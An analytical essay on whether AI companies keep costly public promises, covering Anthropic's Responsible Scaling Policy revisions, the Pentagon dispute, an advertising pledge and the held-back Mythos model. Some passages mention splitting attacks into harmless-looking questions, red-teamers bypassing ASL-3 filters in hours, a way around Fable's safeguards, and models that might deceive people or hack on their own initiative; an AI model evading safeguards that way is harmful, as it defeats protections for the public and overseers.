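This kind of design can make safety promises harder to keep, because a company that can't read any conversations can't do the monitoring that Anthropic wanted to keep businesses' prompts for. Marlinspike calls the current system of scoring users' behaviour mass surveillance, and would rather monitor the AI models. Developers would train narrow models, each to spot one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general ones. This might catch a model that deceives people or breaks into computers on its own initiative. It is less clear how it would stop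 a person who splits an attack into harmless-looking questions, since a model that answers them may be behaving normally.

Encryption also prevents the company from ever having the information it has promised not to use. A developer can't do the same with a dangerous model, because it has to build the model to test it and could release it at any time afterwards. But it could make some breaches easier to see. For example, confidential computing runs software in a protected part of a chip and can give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running. A developer might use it to show that a promised safeguard was switched on.

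Whittaker warns that confidential computing still lets providers decide how much privacy they guarantee, and the same would be true of safety. The evidence it produces could show that a particular filter had checked a request, but not that the filter was good enough or that the company wasn't running another copy of the model without it.

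## Why did AI companies withdraw safety promises they had advertised?

Anthropic's promise to hold back a dangerous model was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company's board could rewrite. The board did so in February 2026, before the promise had ever forced Anthropic to pause. By contrast, encryption stops Signal's managers from reading messages even if they change their minds about privacy.

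### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but don't yet make a catastrophe significantly more likely. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

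The if-then commitments worked as follows:

1. Anthropic would test its models for ASL-3 capabilities every three months, and whenever effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods.
2. If a model triggered the tests and the safeguards for storing an ASL-3 model were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue training.
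3. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and study the model.
4. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would resume only once those safeguards were in place.

Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoids triggering them will have at most four times as much effective compute by the next test, which is less than the sixfold increase that would make it dangerous.

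The company committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This made the commitment to pause more credible, because a company that would go bankrupt if it stopped is unlikely to stop.

Anthropic advertised its pause commitment. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government support for such policies, the company called the commitment perhaps the most notable part of the RSP and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Hatfield-Dodds (2023), an Anthropic employee, wrote that the company had "formally committed" to pausing. According to a TIME article quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats*, Anthropic's leaders spent years presenting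 the promise as evidence that the company would resist market pressure to rush.

### How the escape clause widened

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow exception that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development made a global catastrophe imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would have to consult governments first and, as far as possible, explain its decision in public. But the company wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous too.

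Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed something close to that excuse. Anthropic wrote, again in a footnote, that it might lower its safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk to the world by reaching, or being about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate.

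The trouble with this reasoning is that every company can use it. If five companies all release unsafe models, each can truthfully say the world would be almost as dangerous without its model.

Anthropic also weakened its preparations for a pause, replacing a promise to arrange its finances with one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". It still opened the policy by calling it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and kept that wording in version 2.2 in May 2025. The summary made the promise look much firmer than the footnotes did.

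Version 2.2 also narrowed a safeguard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 security standard had covered model theft by most insiders, but the new version excluded all sophisticated ones. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog and argued that criminals were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That may be right, but a company can make a promise easier to keep by redefining its terms, without withdrawing it.

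### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. Dario Amodei and Anthropic's board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The table compares it with the previous version, drawing mainly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

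| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause or withhold the model, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
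| A model that can do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No longer a threshold |
| Public plans and reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | Also a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic withdrew promises about future safeguards, which would have been harder to build, but did not lower any safeguard it already had. The new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund consider this a real improvement, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it.

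Williams and Freund point out that both versions of Anthropic's policy made its future safeguards depend on its competitors, but with opposite defaults. Under the old policy, the company started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals went ahead without any. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The default matters most when companies know little about each other. If Anthropic can't tell how safe its rivals' unreleased models are, the new policy doesn't require the strong safeguards that the old one would have kept in place.

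Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. But Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these conditions apply.

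Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold just as it was becoming relevant. Two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by such models, and it published a report for Opus 4.6, but the new policy no longer required it to show that the risk was acceptable.

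Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1 it said it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a risk report. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of these restored the general promise to pause.

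In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified what counts as dramatically faster AI progress, one of the ways a model can qualify as highly capable. Anthropic defines it as double the normal rate, or two years' progress in one. If better hardware and methods normally increase effective compute ninefold in a year, it would have to increase 81-fold. AI must also plausibly be a large part of the reason. Anthropic added in version 3.4 that a dramatic speedup from AI tools would not count if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress constant. It argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady trend does not suggest. But the definition also determines when some of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply, so changing it can matter as much as changing the promises.

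### Why Anthropic said it could not keep the promise

Anthropic's explanation is partly that its capability thresholds were ambiguous. It had expected that when a model reached one, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its test results were too uncertain to be persuasive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thinks this uncertainty could last a long time. He expects that if Anthropic paused during that time, people would think it was raising a false alarm (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

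Regulation also moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and American federal policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky adds that officials care a lot about whether a safeguard would slow the industry, and find it much easier to require what companies already do.

Some safeguards were beyond any single company. The research institute RAND had concluded that protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need roughly this level of protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing development almost as much.

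Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone, and hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. It therefore made a promise that it might not be able to keep without help, but did not make that condition prominent.

Finally, rivals were unlikely to wait. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that the pause could help them raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that a company's call for a general slowdown has more influence when the company is winning.

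These are the arguments of the race models, but a pause by the leader could still give regulators useful time or reveal how seriously the company's own experts take the risk. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising one before anyone can specify those circumstances.

The Pentagon was threatening Anthropic the same week over its refusal to allow certain military uses, but that dispute is unlikely to have caused the change. Karnofsky had begun pushing for it in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, another employee, said that colleagues had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei had told an interviewer how strong it was earlier in the month of the change.

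Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's much longer defence discusses whether customers would mind. Anthropic had hoped that the original policy would motivate its staff, encourage other companies to copy it and persuade governments to act, but it did not list winning customers among its aims.

### When admitting danger is too expensive

Karnofsky argues that the promise made it harder for Anthropic to be honest about risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop developing new models. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards would be good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he didn't want to keep relying on its ability to resist that pressure. Williams and Freund likewise describe an incentive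 not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

Whether a company admits that its model has crossed a safety threshold can depend on how much the admission would cost. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and declaring this would force a pause that costs $5 billion. If it stays silent and the model has crossed the threshold, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will prove it, which would cost the company $20 billion. The expected cost of silence is 50% × 10% × $20 billion, or $1 billion, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. If the threshold instead required a $500 million safeguard, declaring would cost less than silence.

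Anthropic's record fits this pattern. In May 2025 it was unsure whether its new model needed ASL-3 protections, but it turned them on and later called the cost reasonable. It became much more worried about distorted judgements when the next step might be a long pause. The more a company has to give up to keep a safety promise, the less we can trust it to decide when the promise applies.

Version 3.0 addresses this by making it easier to admit danger. Anthropic can report that its models pose a high risk and still release them, provided it explains why. This should make the reports more candid, but it also makes them less powerful because, as Williams and Freund argue, such a report would attract much less attention than a pause. Anthropic could have kept the requirement to pause and let someone else judge whether it had reached the threshold, but then it would have given up control over when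 to stop.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Many people believed the 2023 promise was binding, partly because Anthropic's staff told them so. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. He also recalled someone complaining that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. By his account, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

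Hubinger answered that he had only been describing the policy at the time, not promising that it would never change. Habryka objected that a promise is not a commitment if the company that made it can change it at any time. He imagined a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them all. Even if the website had followed its own rules, its users would be right to feel that it had broken its word.

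The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the criticisms in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, accused Anthropic of using the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas partly agreed, writing that Anthropic and many of its employees, including himself, had made the policy sound more ironclad than it was, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". But he disputed the claim about regulation, because he thought the company had wanted to show that if-then rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

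Karnofsky replied that he had never seen a unilateral pause as a goal. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on the general idea of such policies, and METR's proposal had included an escape clause for cases where rivals went ahead. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a stronger impression, but disagreed that the company could change its policy whenever it liked, because this change had taken him a year of hard work.

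Karnofsky also argued that a promise can be useful even if a company can break it. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something like the RSP. He thinks they cooperated mainly because employees knew that their leaders had publicly set the goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. He would rather use that pressure on goals that are ambitious but achievable.

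Habryka doubted that the software made much difference because he thought someone could get past it with about ten hours' work. One of his examples involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover. A member of the team behind that example replied that they had later got past the biology filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and that Anthropic had then fixed the problem. Defences like these would slow down an amateur but might not stop a determined group. But Karnofsky's example shows that a promise can change what a company does, even if the company would abandon it once it seriously conflicted with its interests.

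Williams and Freund ended up with a mixed view. Their first reaction was negative, because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worried that other companies, 11 of which had adopted similar frameworks, would weaken their own without adding anything in return. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They argued that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

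But they had never thought that Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the realistic alternative was for Anthropic to keep the promise until it became inconvenient, then use the escape clause and argue that the added risk was small. They preferred an open change, with public reports and goals that people could check. They concluded that whether the change would do more good than harm depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

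Mowshowitz agreed that withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later, but thought Anthropic should still face consequences for having made it. Even Habryka thought abandoning the old policy was right, since he had always considered it unworkable. So the dispute was more about how much to believe Anthropic's future promises than about whether it should have kept this one. Habryka suggested that the company say it "intends" to do things rather than that it is "committed" to them.

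Withdrawing a promise openly gives people time to adjust, which they would not get if they discovered a breach after a dangerous model was in use. But it also lets a company benefit from a promise for years and then cancel it before having to sacrifice anything. If people expect this, they should give little weight to promises that require sacrifices only in the distant future.

### How Google and OpenAI loosened theirs

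Google made its best-known AI promise in response to protests by its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google deleted that list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika did not discuss the deleted promises in the post, so Google was much less open about its change than Anthropic would be a year later.

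Google's old promise protected people whom a weapon might injure or a government might watch, while military customers had reason to want it gone. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, but it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts with the same maximum, so we can't conclude that Google won its contract by dropping the pledge.

OpenAI added an escape clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

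OpenAI's clause is narrower than the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. OpenAI can invoke its clause only after a rival releases a system, whereas Anthropic could invoke its own when a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability. But being safer than the least careful company is a low standard, and OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions.

OpenAI appears to have broken another promise without announcing it. In July 2023 it said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote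 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

The promise was hard to enforce because its wording was ambiguous. It could have meant a fifth of that computing power every year, or a fifth in total, about 5% a year. Customers could not check whether OpenAI met either version, because outsiders could not see how it divided its computers between projects. The public learned that something was wrong only because former employees talked.

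### When the promise protected Anthropic's own users

In 2025 Anthropic also changed a promise that protected its users. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it had called privacy one of its core principles. It said it trained its models on users' data only with their explicit permission, and that it had not used any such data so far.

In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their new chats and coding sessions. It said the data would make its models more capable and its safety systems more accurate. Users had until 8 October to choose. If they agreed, Anthropic could keep the data for up to five years. If they refused, it would still delete most conversations after about 30 days.

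Anthropic showed existing users a large button for accepting the new terms and a smaller switch, already on, for training. Someone who clicked the button without reading would have agreed to training. Few people change a default, so this design probably produced far more agreement than a switch that was initially off. Anthropic could still argue that it had kept its word, because it asked for permission.

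The change did not apply to businesses that bought Claude for their staff or built products on it. These businesses had contracts and lawyers, as well as confidential information to protect, and they provided most of Anthropic's revenue. Consumers had less power to object. A company may therefore keep even a promise about customers' own data longer for the customers whose departure would hurt it most.

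### Did the reversals cost the companies customers?

None of these changes had a commercial cost that outsiders could easily see. Claude rose to the top of the App Store less than a week after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its gains in paying customers lasted into May. Some customers may have left over the RSP change, but the Pentagon dispute was bringing in so many new users that it would have hidden a modest loss. Still, if many customers had chosen Claude because of the promise, withdrawing it would probably have had a more visible effect.

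The evidence about the other companies is just as indirect. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell about 7% the day after it changed its AI principles, but the company had also just reported disappointing cloud sales. In the third quarter of 2025, its cloud revenue was 34% higher than a year earlier. OpenAI continued to gain users rapidly after it added its escape clause, and consumers kept signing up for Claude after Anthropic began training on their chats. Fast growth can hide customers leaving, so we can conclude only that any losses were small compared with these businesses' other sources of growth.

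Employees reacted more visibly than customers. Leike left OpenAI, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of Google DeepMind's staff in London were trying to join a union, partly because Google had dropped its pledge on weapons. Staff knew about the promises, cared about them and in some cases had taken the job because of them, so they had more reason to pay attention than most customers did.

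Anthropic's motives are hard to judge because withdrawing the promise did not hurt its business. A company that cared only about profit would want to drop a promise its customers did not reward before keeping it became expensive, but so would a company that sincerely believed pausing alone would make the world less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead. Whether it keeps that promise would be better evidence of its motives, because its rivals would be too far behind to justify going ahead. Delaying could mean holding back the most valuable product in the industry when no rival could match it.

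## Which costly promises have AI companies kept, and at what price?

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Amodei refused despite the government's threats to punish the company. Anthropic soon had to give something up to keep these limits, which it had never had to do for its promise to pause.

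### Two limits the Pentagon rejected

Anthropic had worked closely with the military until then. It was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it had loosened its usual terms for national security customers. But its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Hegseth had told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which ruled out such limits.

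In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why the law was not enough to prevent mass surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed any lawful use would also allow this kind of surveillance.

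Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, was narrower. He thought they might one day be critical for national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit without breaking its word once models became reliable enough. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed that the models were unreliable but blamed Anthropic for hyping them for years. "He caused this mess," she said of Amodei in the Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried.

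The Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

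### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

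OpenAI argued that these terms protected people better than Anthropic's had. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and it would keep control of the software that blocks forbidden uses. Its engineers with security clearance would work alongside the military. It also said that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so the government could not loosen the limits by later changing those laws and policies.

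This argument is reasonable, because a ban in a contract does little if the supplier cannot see what a customer is doing on a classified network, and OpenAI's engineers might notice a breach. But the original wording did not clearly stop the Pentagon from buying and analysing personal data, which was Amodei's main example.

On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment to its Pentagon contract that prohibited intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under the contract. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the two sides had not formally signed the new version by the next morning.

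The Decoder credits the change to OpenAI employees who publicly questioned the deal and to users who left for Claude. So within days, pressure from employees and users improved a promise that mainly protects other people. That is some of the best evidence for a race to the top, although OpenAI probably gave up little, since by its account the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

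The amendment did not satisfy everyone. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" had raised more questions about how far it would go to please the government. The amendment's use of "intentionally" and "deliberate" leaves room for dispute about surveillance that is a by-product of something else. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the new wording but added that people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

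### What the courts have decided

The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge the label in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explains how the laws differ in its appeal brief.

| Law behind the label | Court | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in California | Blocked in March, ruled unconstitutional in August |
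| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld in September, Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and criticised the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that in August the court found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

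The Washington court, however, declined on 8 April to suspend the other label while it considered the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk.

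On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

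The trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If the ruling stands, other companies that limit how the military may use their products could lose more than their military contracts.

### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic's possible losses elsewhere were much larger. Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, said in a court filing on 9 March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

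Four days earlier, Amodei (2026) had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label did not affect the vast majority of them, because it applied only when they used Claude directly in a Pentagon contract. His statement and Rao's estimate could both be true, because customers might avoid Claude out of caution even if the law didn't require it, and Rao tried to allow for this in the estimate. But Amodei was reassuring customers, so he had a reason to play down the label's effects, while Rao was helping to persuade a court that the damage was serious and had a reason to emphasize them.

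Rao's figure was also a forecast, made before anyone knew how many new customers the dispute would attract, so it is a better measure of the risk Anthropic took than of what it eventually lost. That risk was at least ten times the value of the contract, and Amodei knew about the threatened label when he refused.

The founders' convictions are the most likely explanation for Anthropic's refusal, perhaps helped by the knowledge that many employees shared them. Consumers moving to Claude can't have caused it, because most moved afterwards. Anthropic's leaders might have hoped for that reaction, but betting billions of dollars on it would have been reckless. Investor support doesn't explain the refusal either. Some investors worried that it would harm the company's brand, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. By December, Anthropic had kept its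 limits through more than nine months of pressure.

Amodei says Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That was probably more than the Pentagon contract was worth, but the decision fitted American policy and could have won the company goodwill in Washington. The Pentagon refusal is better evidence of conviction because it made the company a powerful enemy.

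### Keeping advertisements out of Claude

Customers have a much more obvious role in Anthropic's promise not to show advertisements, which it made in February 2026, just as OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT. Sam Altman had said at Harvard in 2024 that he saw advertising as a "last resort". That was not a promise, but it suggests that OpenAI once found advertising unattractive too.

OpenAI's main reason for changing course is that advertising pays for free access. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes a free service that more than a billion people use each week. Most of them would presumably not pay for a subscription. OpenAI shows advertisements to people who use the free version or the cheap Go subscription. According to 杨 (2026), in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*, OpenAI has promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, prevent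 them from influencing those answers, and give advertisers no access to private chats.

Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled advertisements would change what the company tries to achieve. In its example, when someone mentions having trouble sleeping, an assistant with no advertisers would look for the cause, while one with advertisers might also look for something to sell. Advertising would also give the company a reason to keep people talking longer, although the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic adds that advertising tends to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on it.

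That last worry fits the history of Facebook, and ChatGPT's advertising has grown quickly. By the end of August it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate had reached $2 billion before the Christmas shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. The last figure may reflect a seasonal peak. OpenAI expected total revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so even at $2 billion a year, advertising would be a small but useful part of its income.

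### Why the pledge is cheaper for Anthropic

These figures allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic gives up by not selling advertisements. By Sensor Tower's estimate, Claude had about 22% as many users as ChatGPT at the end of May. If Anthropic earned as much per user from advertising as OpenAI did at the $2 billion rate, it would take in about $440 million a year. If advertising income depended on visits instead, the figure would be less than $250 million, because people use ChatGPT more often than Claude. Anthropic's profit would be smaller than either figure, because it would have to pay to build and run an advertising business.

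Losing that money hurts a company less if other customers already pay its bills. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom five pay $20 a month and 95 pay nothing. Showing advertisements to the 95 would bring in $190 a year at $2 each, while the five subscribers pay $1,200. The company would lose more than it gained if just one of the five cancelled in protest. If it also earned $4,800 a year from businesses, losing a little over 3% of its income from paying customers would cancel the gain. (These sums ignore the cost of serving each customer, which would make the lost profit smaller.)

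Selling advertisements would risk some of Anthropic's goodwill with businesses for a small addition to its revenue. Those businesses might not care whether other people see advertisements, but they chose Anthropic partly because they believe it acts in its customers' interests. A company with a billion users who mostly don't pay has a much stronger reason to sell advertisements.

The pledge is therefore the kind of promise that competition for trust can support. Users benefit from it directly and would notice an obvious breach, and it costs Anthropic little. It would also be embarrassing for Anthropic to start running ads like OpenAI's after paying to mock them during the Super Bowl.

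Anthropic's website still carried the pledge in October 2026, but eight months is a short test, especially while the company's other income was growing. WhatsApp also kept advertising out for years while it charged a fee. Anthropic's pledge would be harder to keep if business sales slowed, if free users became much more expensive to serve, or if shareholders asked why the company was forgoing advertising when it had made billions for its rival.

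Shopping could test the pledge sooner. Anthropic wants Claude to find and buy products for users, and says that the user rather than an advertiser should start these purchases. Anthropic might still charge shops a commission on each sale. A commission is not an advertisement, but Anthropic would then earn more when Claude recommended one shop over another, which is close to the conflict of interest it says it wants to avoid.

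### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On CyberGym, a test that uses real vulnerabilities, it scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had access to similar models.

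Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. When someone asks Fable for help in a dangerous area of biology or cybersecurity, the company blocks the answer and usually has a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, respond instead. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable when it did because it felt more confident in these safeguards.

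On this account, Anthropic lost sales by being cautious, since customers wanted the model and a rival might have released something similar in the meantime. But the loss was limited, because Anthropic could still sell access to the selected organisations and delayed the public release by only two months. No specific public promise seems to have required this caution, since Anthropic had already dropped its general promise to pause.

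Sceptics saw the delay as marketing. Low (2026), reposting an article about the release, quotes the view that Mythos was a real advance, but that telling people "You can’t have this; it’s too strong" was also clever marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a particular reason to want investors to think its model was powerful. But it could have had good reasons to withhold Mythos and still have benefited from the publicity.

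A shortage of computing power could also have reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by waiting to release Mythos. Large models need a lot of computing power, and AI companies cannot buy as many chips as they want. If Anthropic's chips were already busy serving paying customers, releasing Mythos would have meant taking computing power away from other products. Fable's price suggests that it was expensive to run. Customers pay $10 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they send and $50 for every million the model produces. The shortage could explain why the delay was easier to accept, but not why Anthropic put so much work into safeguards that blocked paying customers' requests.

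Any lost sales should therefore count as weaker evidence than the Pentagon refusal. Anthropic also had selfish reasons to be careful, since an attack carried out with its newest model would have damaged its reputation and made regulation more likely.

The government soon accused Anthropic of not being careful enough. On 12 June, three days after the release, it ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut both models down. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety.

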